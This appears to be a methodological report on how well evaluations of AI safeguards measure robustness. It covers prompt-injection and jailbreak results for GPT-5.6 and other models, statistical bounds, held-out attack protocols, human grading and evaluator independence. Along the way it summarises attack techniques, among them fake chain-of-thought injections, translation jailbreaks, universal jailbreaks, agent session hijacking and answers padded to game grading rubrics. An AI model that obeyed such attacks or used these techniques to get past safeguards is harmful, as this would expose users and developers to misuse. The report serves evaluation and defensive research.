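| One dataset in each domain | The tasks and scenarios | Robustness above 50% |
| All agentic coding | Attacks in that domain | Robustness above 50% |
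| Repeated red-teaming exercise | The scenarios, and attacks fitted to GPT-5.6 | ASR below 4% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | The attackers | No true success |

Robustness is the share of attacks that the model resisted. It reached 89% in the best of the first three tests, but almost half of the attacks still worked in the worst. Some of these failures come from mislabelled or ambiguous cases, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model below 100%. Robustness rose during training even though GPT-5.6 was not trained on these attacks, which is evidence that it learned more than the training examples.

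For the first test, the researchers measured how often each attack succeeded over several trials against a defending model, then trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. This is harder than a random split, but both halves have the same author, and two versions of one idea can easily end up in different halves. Some attacks also reach the stronger half by luck and would do slightly worse on a repeat even against an unchanged model, which makes the final robustness look a little too high. This can't explain the rise in robustness, because the attacks stayed the same throughout.

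Agentic coding was a demanding test in one way, because GPT-Red had been trained to attack in that domain and GPT-5.6 had not been trained to resist those attacks, but it is only one domain. The caption of the paper's results chart also mentions holding out whole "classes of previously successful attacks". The method description, however, covers only the split by strength, the datasets and the coding domain, so it is unclear whether OpenAI ever held out an entire attack family.

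### The repeated exercise and the human attacks

In the repeated exercise, GPT-Red attacked every OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the competition's scenarios. It could try its attacks on the model it was targeting and revise them, so this was an adaptive test of GPT-5.6 itself. The agents ran without the extra protections of OpenAI's products, so the attack success rate is higher than a real attacker would achieve.

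The figure of below 4% is an average over attempts, whereas the 84% against GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded, so comparing the two would greatly exaggerate the progress. If 4% of attempts succeed on average, 15 attempts at each scenario could break anywhere from 4% of the scenarios, if the same few always break, to 46%, if all are equally vulnerable.

GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red. GPT-Red could adjust its attacks during the exercise, but it had received no further training against GPT-5.6. Another experiment by Wallace and colleagues suggests that such training would strengthen the attacker. They saved versions of an attacker and a defender at different points in self-play and matched them against each other. Later attackers did better against almost every version of the defender. OpenAI expects the same to happen with its production models,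 and plans to use each more robust model to train a stronger attacker.

The fall in ASR over successive models in the exercise has a similar weakness, because those models had probably all trained on attacks from versions of GPT-Red. OpenAI used earlier versions to train its previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

The human attacks avoid this problem because GPT-Red did not write them. When OpenAI replayed them against GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, which a person inspected and found to be a grading error. But the competitors wrote these attacks in 2025 for earlier models, and attacks often fail to transfer even between models that have no added defence. The result therefore shows that old human attacks no longer work, but not how people would do if they could practise on GPT-5.6. Also, inspecting only the apparent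 successes can lower the ASR but not raise it, because any success that the grader missed stays hidden.

### Direct injections and jailbreaks

OpenAI separately tested direct injections, in which the user's own message tries to override instructions from the developer or from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's announcement, Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On a single family, which OpenAI calls Fake Chain-of-Thought, robustness rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. The remaining failure rate of 4.1% is about 80 times the overall figure. The two test sets differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but an attacker would choose the family that works best.

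An early version of GPT-Red had discovered this family before OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, and nothing in the paper suggests that OpenAI kept it out of the training data. Five of the six direct-injection benchmarks use attacks from GPT-Red or related attackers. The sixth, TensorTrust, comes from an online game in which people attacked one another's defences. Most of these results therefore support the first claim in the list of designs, that the defence works on new attacks from a familiar generator.

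The authors accept that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on conversations of several turns and on jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, reports that Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 in a test of jailbreaks over several turns. OpenAI calls the test unfinished and its results "directional rather than definitive", but they show no sign that training against prompt injections made the model harder to jailbreak.

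### Outside tests of GPT-5.6

When OpenAI published these results, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* noted that they came from OpenAI's own evaluation framework and that independent testing was still needed. Some outside results now exist and are less favourable.

Anthropic tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a competitor's model, for the system card of Claude Opus 5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures. Attackers had a 20.0% chance of succeeding against Sol within 15 attempts, compared with 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, and Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI.

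The 20.0% is consistent with OpenAI's result of below 4% per attempt, because such an average allows anything from 4% to 46% over 15 attempts. The trends are harder to reconcile, because OpenAI found steady improvement up to GPT-5.6, while Anthropic found almost none between GPT-5.5 and Sol. Sol may have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular, but differences in the scenarios or the models' settings could also explain the discrepancy. Anthropic helped design the benchmark, which is a reason to be careful about its models' lead over OpenAI's, but this matters less when comparing two OpenAI models.

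In *Climbing the Hill*, a university team (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) started its attacks after release. The team trained a small attacker model using only black-box queries to commercial models, then gave it ten attempts at each of 560 cases in AgentDyn, a benchmark of agent tasks. The attacker succeeded in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6 Terra. Without further training, it succeeded in 47.3% of cases against the newer GPT-6 Luna. Two existing methods of training an attacker had scored 0% against both GPT-5.6 models, so a tester who used only those methods would have reported a perfect defence.

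About a third of the AgentDyn cases came from the part that the team had also used for training, which favours the attacker. This made little difference for Luna, against which the attacker succeeded in 96.1% of cases in that part and in 97.0% and 87.8% in the other two. Against Terra, it succeeded in 58.3% of cases in that part and in 45.0% and 31.7% in the other two. On AgentDojo, which the team did not use for training, the attacker succeeded with ten attempts in 72.5% of cases against Luna and 29.9% against Terra, while AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against either.

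OpenAI's system card also includes a test with known prompt injections, but its results give little indication of how the models fare against a trained attacker. In the harder version, Luna resisted 89.7% of attacks, Sol 91.0% and Terra 94.6%. The university team's attacker succeeded on a single attempt in AgentDyn 69.6% of the time against Luna and 18.3% against Terra. The scenarios differ, but Luna and Terra were about 5 percentage points apart on known attacks and about 51 points apart when someone trained an attacker against them.

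UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds before launch, with more access than a real attacker would have. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, often within hours. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works on many requests without redesign. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

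### What zero successes can show

Suppose that a defence stops all n attacks in a test. If each attack independently has a probability p of working, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is close to 3/n. Any higher value of p would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

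| Independent cases, none successful | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Wallace and colleagues report the result of the human attacks on GPT-5.6 as a percentage without the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on that rate.

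Independence is a strong assumption, because attacks from one family tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that the 300 attacks consist of 60 from each of five families. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks in the same family, the 300 attacks provide about as much evidence as

300 / (1 + 59ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1 that is about 43 attacks, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 7%. With ρ = 1 it is five attacks, and the bound is 45%. The test itself can't reveal ρ, since every attack had the same outcome. An evaluator would have to estimate it by running the attacks on an undefended model, and the correlation may be different once the defence is in place.

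Many readers of a safety report want to know how a defence handles attack families that the test did not include. For that question, the sample size is the number of families tested, however many attacks each contains. If none of five families produced a success, the share of all families that would succeed could be as high as 45%. Writing another thousand attacks from the same five families would not lower this figure. Lowering it to 10% takes 29 families without a success. If the test holds out only one domain, such as agentic coding, and no attack succeeds there, the share of all domains in which attacks would succeed could still be as high as 95%.

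Even these bounds hold only if the evaluator draws attack families at random from those that attackers will use. In practice, evaluators test the families they know, and developers have usually heard of those too. Suppose attackers have 20 families and one beats the defence. Five families drawn at random will miss it 75% of the time, but an attacker who tries all 20 will find it.

The bound also applies only to the number of attempts the test allowed per case. If each of 300 cases allowed one try, a true rate of 1% per try is still possible, which is enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of times. If the grader also misses half of the successful attacks, zero recorded successes in 300 cases only bounds the true rate at about 2%.

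### Freeze, test and retire

A held-out test stays clean only if nobody uses its results to change the defence and then counts the same test again. The following procedure guards against that:

1. The developers freeze the defence. They record the model version, filters, standing instructions and reasoning setting.
2. The evaluator fixes the rules in writing: the grader, the definition of success, the attacker's access and feedback, the number of attempts and the result that would count as a pass.
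3. Attackers who contributed nothing to the training start work on the frozen version.
4. The evaluator calculates the score once, and publishes it for each attack family along with the number of families.
5. The evaluator retires the attacks. The developers may now study them and train on them, but the attacks no longer count as held-out for this defence or its successors.
6. If the developers change the defence, they go back to the first step with new attacks.

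A model's name may not be enough to record which version was tested. In August 2026 OpenAI put a new model called GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while its coding product Codex kept the July model of the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the update, distinguishes the two models by month. It also gives safety results at the lowest reasoning settings, whereas Wallace and colleagues tested at roughly the high setting. A result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore come from either model, at different reasoning settings.

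Evaluators have to define success before the test because the definition can change the measured success rate several-fold. In *BrowseSafe++*, the revised attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57% of the time when the goal was to alter the agent's answer, and 7.90% when it was to change something in an application. An evaluator who chose between these goals after seeing the results could report whichever rate supported their argument. The number of attempts has to be set in advance for the same reason.

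Developers who want to see scores before the final version is ready should get them from a separate development set, so that they don't pick a version that did well on the final set by luck. If they don't have the resources for two sets, the evaluator can tell them only whether they passed or failed, and count how often they ask. The count has to continue from one release to the next, because developers carry what they learned from the last test into the next model.

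OpenAI's system card shows why an attack should be retired from testing once developers have used it to improve a defence. During an internal search for universal jailbreaks, the best one succeeded 10.0% of the time. OpenAI added protections in response, and the rate for that attack fell to 0%. This confirms that the repair worked against that attack, but it doesn't measure resistance to new jailbreaks, and UK AISI kept finding others. When developers make repairs after the last round of testing, they also launch a version that no new attacker has tested.

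Retired attacks are still useful for checking that old weaknesses have not returned. OpenAI's basic test of known injections in connectors (links to services such as email) now serves this purpose. GPT-5.5 and the July and August versions of Sol all scored 1.000 on it, so it can't show further improvement. Anthropic dropped an older benchmark because its models had almost reached the maximum score.

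The procedure's main drawback is that it uses up attacks. Suppose an evaluator has 15 unused attack families and expects to test three releases. Using all 15 on the first release gives an upper bound of 18% if none succeeds, but leaves none for the other two. Using five per release gives a bound of 45% each time if none succeeds. New families are hard to invent, so the developer of a frequently updated model will usually have to accept a weak claim about unknown families or pay for new attackers at each major release.

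An attack on one version of a model may well work on the next, so an evaluator who saves effort by testing small updates less thoroughly may miss this. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and reached an ASR of 82.3% within ten attempts. Against version 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection, the same attacker reached 73.9% without further training. A developer who claims that an update fixed a weakness should therefore at least rerun the attacker that found it.

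### Secret tests and repeatable results

Attacks stay held-out only while the developers don't have them, which conflicts with the usual expectation that researchers publish enough for others to repeat their work. GPT-Red is an extreme case. OpenAI keeps the model private so that criminals can't use it and, as Yin and colleagues point out, hasn't released the details of the training recipe either. Nobody outside the company can rerun the exercise that produced the figure of below 4%, read the attacks or check how the grader scored them.

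Anyone can rerun a public benchmark such as AgentDojo and find mistakes in its grading, but they can also train on its cases, deliberately or by accident. Yin and colleagues released the code for their attack, so others can check it and developers can train against it. A low attack success rate against it would therefore be weaker evidence of robustness in a later model than in one tested today.

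Delayed publication keeps the attacks private while they are in use and lets others check the results later. Before the test, the evaluator publishes the rules, the grader and a cryptographic fingerprint of the attack set. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the set, and it reveals nothing useful about the contents. After retiring the attacks, the evaluator releases them so that others can confirm that they match the fingerprint and regrade the answers. Some attacks will still be too dangerous to publish, for example if they work on other companies' products. The evaluator could share these with a few outside researchers under an agreement.

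Secrecy is also hard to maintain during the test. When an evaluator attacks a commercial model over the internet, the developer's servers receive every attack, and the developer may be able to keep the attacks and train on them unless the two have agreed otherwise. An evaluator should therefore treat a secret set of attacks as exposed after one run on a hosted model, even if it never published the set.

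Researchers may become unable to repeat a test exactly, because companies withdraw old versions of their models. Saved answers let others repeat the grading, but not the attack. A more informative repeat would have new attackers write new attacks with the same rules, access and budget, much as researchers once collected new images to check the results on ImageNet. If the ASR stays low, the claim no longer depends on one secret set of attacks. If it rises sharply, either the first set was easier to defend against or its attackers were weaker, and the saved attacks from both tests would help to tell which.

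## What human grading adds and how to do it

Keeping attacks out of training does not ensure that the answers in the final test are labelled correctly. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise harmful answers and tested them on 42,899 answers to requests from JailbreakBench and AILuminate, two benchmarks not used in training. But the labels came with the benchmarks and describe the requests, and nobody labelled the answers themselves.

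Suppose a test contains 1,000 answers to harmful requests, and 950 of them are refusals. If the labels come from the requests, all 1,000 answers count as harmful. A grader that judged every answer correctly would flag 50 and appear to have a recall of 5%, while a grader that looked only at the requests would get a perfect score.

The published scores do not quite fit this description either. The larger classifier flagged 13.44% of the answers with a precision of 0.304 and a recall of 0.854, which implies that about 4.8% of the answers were labelled harmful. JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviours should account for about 7% of the test, before counting any from AILuminate. Elsewhere, the paper calls the labels "human-adjudicated annotations". Readers therefore can't tell what the scores measure, although the test data were properly held out.

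### Three questions about one answer

A person who reads an answer can judge whether the model complied with the request, whether the answer is correct, and whether it would help someone do harm. The three judgements often differ. Suppose that developers tell a model to refuse all questions about baking, and a tester uses a jailbreak to ask how to bake a loaf of bread:

| The model's answer | Did it comply? | Is it correct? | Would it help a beginner bake bread? |
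|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | No | – | No |
| A full recipe that sets the oven to 60°C | Yes | No | No |
| A remark that bread contains flour, water, yeast and salt | Partly | Yes | Hardly |
| A full recipe with the right temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The attack success rate (ASR) over these four answers is 75% if any compliance counts, 50% if the answer must also be correct and 25% if it must be useful. Someone who owns a cookbook gains nothing even from the last answer, so a strict grader could put the ASR at zero.

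A careful reader without special training can usually tell whether the model complied. Judging whether its answer is correct takes a subject expert or an answer key. Judging the potential for harm takes an expert who also knows where beginners get stuck and what they could easily find elsewhere.

Even the first judgement requires someone to read the answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. The attack success rate was 96.0% when a grader searched for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model following StrongREJECT's criteria. The researchers then read the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier had counted 40 of Vicuna's 50 answers as successes. If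 these were the same 50 answers, at least 21 of the 40 counted as successes were only translations.

The classifier also recorded no successes for an attack based on fictional scenarios, while the StrongREJECT criteria gave 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues note that determining which grader was wrong would require independent labels on the individual answers.

### What StrongREJECT asked people

Souly and colleagues asked people mainly about usefulness. Graders had to imagine being a malicious actor with the goal stated in the request, and rate from 1 to 5 how much the answer would help. They had to look up factual claims and deduct points for errors. They also had to ignore disclaimers, since an attacker can skip them, and give partial credit when the model offered advice on a task instead of doing it.

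This scale combines all three judgements, so a rating of 2 does not show whether an answer was correct but thin or detailed but mistaken. Ordinary labellers could use the scale because the researchers had chosen requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, but the same instructions would not work for advanced chemistry.

The automated StrongREJECT grader rates how specific and convincing an answer is, and a wrong recipe can easily be both. Its scores were still close to the human ratings, with an average error of 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. But people had rated most of the answers completely harmless (about three quarters, judging by the reported errors), and the average error on the rest was 0.196. Human grading is therefore most valuable for answers that give some help.

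### Whether jailbroken answers are correct

Experts are scarce, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure correctness without them. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

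tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The second accuracy covers only the questions the model answered. If a model normally solves 90% of the problems but gets 45% of its jailbroken answers right, the tax is 50%. Some jailbreaks barely reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy, while others that succeeded about as often reduced it by up to 92%. Counting only compliance would have made them look equally dangerous.

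Nikolić and colleagues did not find a lower tax in larger versions of Llama. However, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that more capable Claude models lost less accuracy. Over 28 jailbreaks and five science benchmarks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Under the strongest jailbreak, Opus 4.6 lost only 2%. The two studies may disagree partly because many of the jailbreaks in the Claude study encoded the question, and weaker models often failed to decode it.

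For the most capable models, compliance is a better sign of a correct answer than it used to be, but this may not hold for harder tasks. Across all models, the loss was 12.0% on the benchmark requiring the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one requiring the most. In a preliminary test on an agent task, it was 40%. All five benchmarks also used multiple-choice questions, which can't show whether a long set of instructions would work for a beginner.

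Large tests still rarely judge how useful answers are. *AI Security Leaderboard*, for example, grades answers for relevance and practical detail, but not for accuracy or for how much they would add to an attacker's abilities.

### A labelling protocol

An evaluator who wants human labels that others can trust could proceed as follows:

1. Write a rubric that covers each judgement separately, with a cut-off for success and examples of borderline answers.
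2. Ask several people to try the rubric on the same few answers, and rewrite whatever they interpret differently.
3. Mix answers from the defended and undefended models in random order, and remove anything that identifies the model, the defence or the attack.
4. Have two people label each answer independently, without seeing the automated grader's verdict.
5. Calculate their agreement before they discuss anything.
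6. Have a third person settle the disagreements, and keep the original labels.

Some evidence suggests that separating the judgements helps. Mu found that automated graders agreed best with people when the graders split the decision into parts, and the same may be true of human graders. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, is an example to follow for the second step. Five people applied a draft of the standard to two company reports, and the wording was then clarified.

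The third step matters because graders who know that an answer came from the defended model may expect it to be safe. Blinding is never complete, since a defence can have a recognisable style of refusal. It can also hide context that graders need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes disguised answers that make sense only next to the attacker's input. Someone who is not grading should first rewrite such answers in plain language, and the graders should still see the original harmful request.

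### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who label almost everything harmless will agree on most answers even if they pay no attention. If each flags a random 5% of answers, they agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each kept its own flagging rate but chose which answers to flag at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

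Suppose that two people label 200 answers. Both flag 28, both pass 152, the first alone flags 8 and the second alone flags 12. They agree on 180 answers, or 90%. The first flags 18% of the answers and the second 20%, so chance agreement is

0.18 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.692

and kappa is (0.90 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or about 0.68. The evaluator should report this with the number of disagreements, because kappa also depends on how common harmful answers are. A high kappa does not prove that the labels are correct either, since both people may misread an answer in the same way.

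A low kappa may mean that the graders are judging different things. Jeon and colleagues used seven automated graders to label 563,216 answers for training. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two graders, was 0.232. StrongREJECT's method and a prompted Claude model had a pairwise kappa of 0.033, barely better than chance. Jeon and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to some graders looking for compliance while others check a list of harm categories.

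They then raised kappa to about 0.8 by discarding every answer with one to four "harmful" votes, which removed 45.4% of the data. This may be sensible for training a classifier, but doing the same in a final test would remove the answers that most need a human reader.

Some disagreements will remain after discussion because reasonable people interpret the rubric differently. Statistical corrections do not resolve these disagreements. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, for instance, assumes that people agree or have settled their differences by a fixed rule. An evaluator can show how much the ASR depends on that rule by reporting it twice, first counting only the answers that both people flag and then counting those that at least one of them flags. In the example, the two rates are 14% and 24%.

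### Correcting a large automated test

People can rarely read every answer in a large test, but a small random sample of human labels can correct the automated result. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the idea as accepting that the automated judge is biased and measuring the bias, instead of trying to build a better judge. The estimate is

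ASR = machine's rate on all answers + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

Each label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The method is PPI++ with its weight λ set to 1, which is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a machine flags 12% of 2,000 answers as harmful. People label a random 200 of the 2,000, including 24 that the machine flagged. They find that 4 of these flags are wrong and that the machine missed 16 harmful answers. The average difference between the human and machine labels is (16 − 4) / 200, or 6 percentage points. Adding this to the machine's 12% gives a corrected ASR of 18%.

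*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the variance of this estimate, which for the example comes to

0.12 × 0.88 / 2,000 + (0.10 − 0.06²) / 200 = 0.00053

Here 0.10 is the share of the 200 answers on which the person and the machine disagree. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, or about 4.5 percentage points. The formula is for a separate sample of 200, but drawing them from the 2,000 makes little difference. The human labels alone would also give 18%, with a margin of 5.3 points.

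The improvement is modest because this machine misses almost half of the harmful answers. Its 2,000 verdicts help about as much as 76 extra human labels would. More verdicts would not help much, since even an unlimited number would leave the margin at 4.3 points. With a better machine that flagged 18% of the answers and made only two errors of each kind in the sample, the margin would fall to about 2.6 points.

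The sample has to include answers that the machine passed. If people had checked only flagged answers, they would have removed the false alarms and lowered the ASR from 12% to 10%, when the better estimate is 18%. An evaluator who knows roughly how often the machine errs can also sample the two groups at different rates and weight the results by group size. In this example, most of the uncertainty comes from the passed answers because there are so many of them, so it helps to label more of those. Labelling 30 flagged and 170 passed answers would give a margin of 4.3 points, while labelling 100 of each would give 5.1 points, which is worse than a simple random sample.

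### People attacking, language models grading

A test can involve hundreds of people and still rely on automated grading. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of a prototype of its filters for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions.

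An unrestricted model, one without safety training, answered each question, and a language model listed the key points in its answers to form the rubrics. Another language model then checked how many of those points each attacker's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unrestricted model's average. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When answers had to match the unrestricted model's level of detail, no report passed on more than five.

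Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report and for most of the programme allowed one retry after telling the attackers which answers had passed. Attackers therefore had a reason to aim at the rubric. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports did this either by rewording the question until it seemed innocent or by producing very long answers that happened to cover many of the rubric's points. The researchers believe many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest, and that the weakest part of the test was "the evaluation protocol rather than the safeguards themselves".

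This is plausible. When the defence's developers ran a sample of the attackers' inputs on a model without safety training, only about 16% succeeded, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of the questions. However, the developers reached this conclusion after seeing the results, and blind labels from outside experts would have been a stronger test. The rubric could also wrongly fail a correct answer that used a different method from the unrestricted model's, because the answer would match few of the listed points.

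Anthropic's researchers reviewed individual reports and excluded 28 as not applicable. They traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had detected harmful content, and they did not count the jailbreak against the filter. Someone using a product with the same fault would still have received the harmful text, so whether the jailbreak counts depends on whether the claim is about the filter or the whole system.

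Cunningham and colleagues used much the same grading for later versions, with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it passed on more than five:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
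| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

When attackers find so few vulnerabilities, one grading error can change the result considerably. Even if the second system were no better than the first, attackers would find two or fewer vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries about 21% of the time. Experts could read all the answers behind the 20 vulnerabilities (at most 160) and a sample of the answers that narrowly failed. This would take little work compared with the attacks.

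Better grading would not have revealed jailbreaks that the paid programme failed to find. No attack in the programme got the model behind the two-stage filter to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. But according to a footnote, expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the filter, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Limits of human labels

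Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 to have five people rate each of 1,361 answers, or about 37 cents per rating. Their automated grader can score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests for less than $1. Specialists cost far more than ordinary labellers. Souly and colleagues' budget ran out before the labellers had covered the models evenly, so they rated GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to 17 jailbreaks but GPT-4's answers to only 4. If an evaluator shuffles the answers before labelling starts, those labelled before the money runs out will be a random sample.

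Reading violent, hateful or sexual text for hours can distress graders. Evaluators should warn them beforehand, keep sessions short and let them skip answers. They should also record the skipped answers, because these are probably more harmful than average, and leaving them out would lower the attack success rate (ASR).

A correct answer to a dangerous question is itself a hazard, so only vetted experts should see it. StrongREJECT avoided this problem by using questions whose answers are easy to find, and *The Jailbreak Tax* used harmless ones. Neither approach can show whether an answer would help someone with a difficult and dangerous task.

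Experts disagree too. Specialists who rated the requests for *AI Security Leaderboard* agreed less on chemistry and explosives than on other subjects, and noted that a request without a stated purpose can have legitimate uses.

Finally, graders who see the automated grade first may accept it. Suppose that graders in the example with 2,000 answers overlooked half of the automated errors of each kind. They would find 8 missed answers and 2 false alarms, and the corrected ASR would be 15% instead of 18%. The calculated margin would also shrink, because the human and automated grades would appear to match more often. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), chemists avoided this by comparing pairs of answers before they saw the automated comparison.

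## Who runs the evaluation

However carefully an evaluator blinds the graders and renews the attacks, somebody still decides which attacks to run, how to grade them and what to publish. For many of the company results described so far, that was the defence's own developer, which benefits from a low attack success rate (ASR). An outside evaluator removes this conflict of interest only from the parts of the test that it controls. Six questions separate those parts:

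- Who chose the evaluator, and who pays it?
- Who writes the attacks and picks the test requests?
- Who grades the answers, and by what rule?
- What can the evaluator see and change, and for how long?
- Can it publish without the developer's approval?
- Do its findings go back into the developer's training?

An evaluator can be independent in some of these ways but not others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran its own software tests on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw chain of thought and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

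A developer's right to approve results before publication can distort the published record even when every evaluator is honest. If several evaluators each test a defence with a true attack success rate of 20% on 100 cases, and the developer approves only results of 20% or lower, the published results will average about 17%.

### New staff, same attacks and grader

An outside body that repeats the developer's own test can confirm that the developer ran it properly and reported it honestly. It cannot find weaknesses that the test is unable to detect. Take the earlier example of a defence trained against a grader that misses one of ten kinds of harm, which left a true ASR of 3% overall and 30% on the tenth kind. If the evaluator's own grader makes no mistakes, an outside body would get these results:

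| Attacks | Grader | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's | Developer's | 0% |
| Developer's | Evaluator's | 3% |
| Evaluator's, aimed at the tenth kind | Developer's | 0% |
| Evaluator's, aimed at the tenth kind | Evaluator's | 30% |

In the first row, the evaluator is independent in name only. The arrangement in the third row is more common, and it looks more convincing because outsiders do attack the system. But the developer's grader records every successful attack as a failure, and the attackers aren't told that they have found anything. Anthropic's paid test of its prototype filters came close to this design, since the company set the questions, produced the rubrics and decided which reports to exclude.

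A new grader also has to make different mistakes from the developer's grader, or the second and fourth rows will look like the first and third.

### Outside tests in 2025 and 2026

Government bodies have run some of the most thorough outside tests of safeguards. The table compares three of these tests with a set that OpenAI organised using outside experts.

| Test | Who attacked | Requests and rule for success | Result |
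|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | Taking control of the agent's session | Worked about 50% of the time |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, May to August 2025 | UK AISI | OpenAI's definition of misuse | More than a dozen vulnerability reports |
| GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, 2026 | UK AISI | Requests supplied by OpenAI | Universal jailbreak after six hours |
| GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, 2026 | Outside experts in OpenAI's campaigns | Set prompts and rubrics based on the policy | Final version blocked all verified severe jailbreaks |

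OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the first two. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released product. It found two new software flaws, which it first thought were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. CAISI then combined them with an agent hijacking attack. Under certain conditions, this let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

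The grading of this test is hard to dispute, because the attacker either controls the session or does not. Publication was less independent, because CAISI issued a short notice and referred readers to the companies' own posts for details.

For the test of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI models with some protections removed, prototypes, internal policy guidance and the private reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also stopped banning the testers' accounts. This access made the test good at finding weaknesses, but a real attacker would have none of it, so the test gives little evidence of how quickly an attacker would find them.

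UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 partly with materials borrowed from the developer. According to OpenAI's safety report for the model, UK AISI's jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had provided. This result is convincing even though OpenAI provided the requests, because it had no reason to choose ones that would make its model fail. If the attack had failed, the choice of requests would have mattered much more.

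UK AISI has also published results across companies in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which states that the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. For two leading systems released six months apart, the expert time needed to break the biological safeguards rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. Expert time is a useful measure because it does not depend on a fixed list of attacks. But the 10 minutes were spent finding and applying a publicly known weakness, while the later system required a new attack, so part of the 40-fold increase reflects which weaknesses were already public. The report also warns that compliance does not show whether the information was accurate or usable by a beginner.

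The comparison doesn't name either system, so customers can't tell which one took 10 minutes to break. Security concerns can justify withholding names. The New York Times, for example, didn't name another system that UK AISI's team had broken, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), The Star's reprint of the newspaper's report. But when a system is unnamed, outsiders can't compare the finding with the developer's own claims.

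### Competitions and tests by rivals

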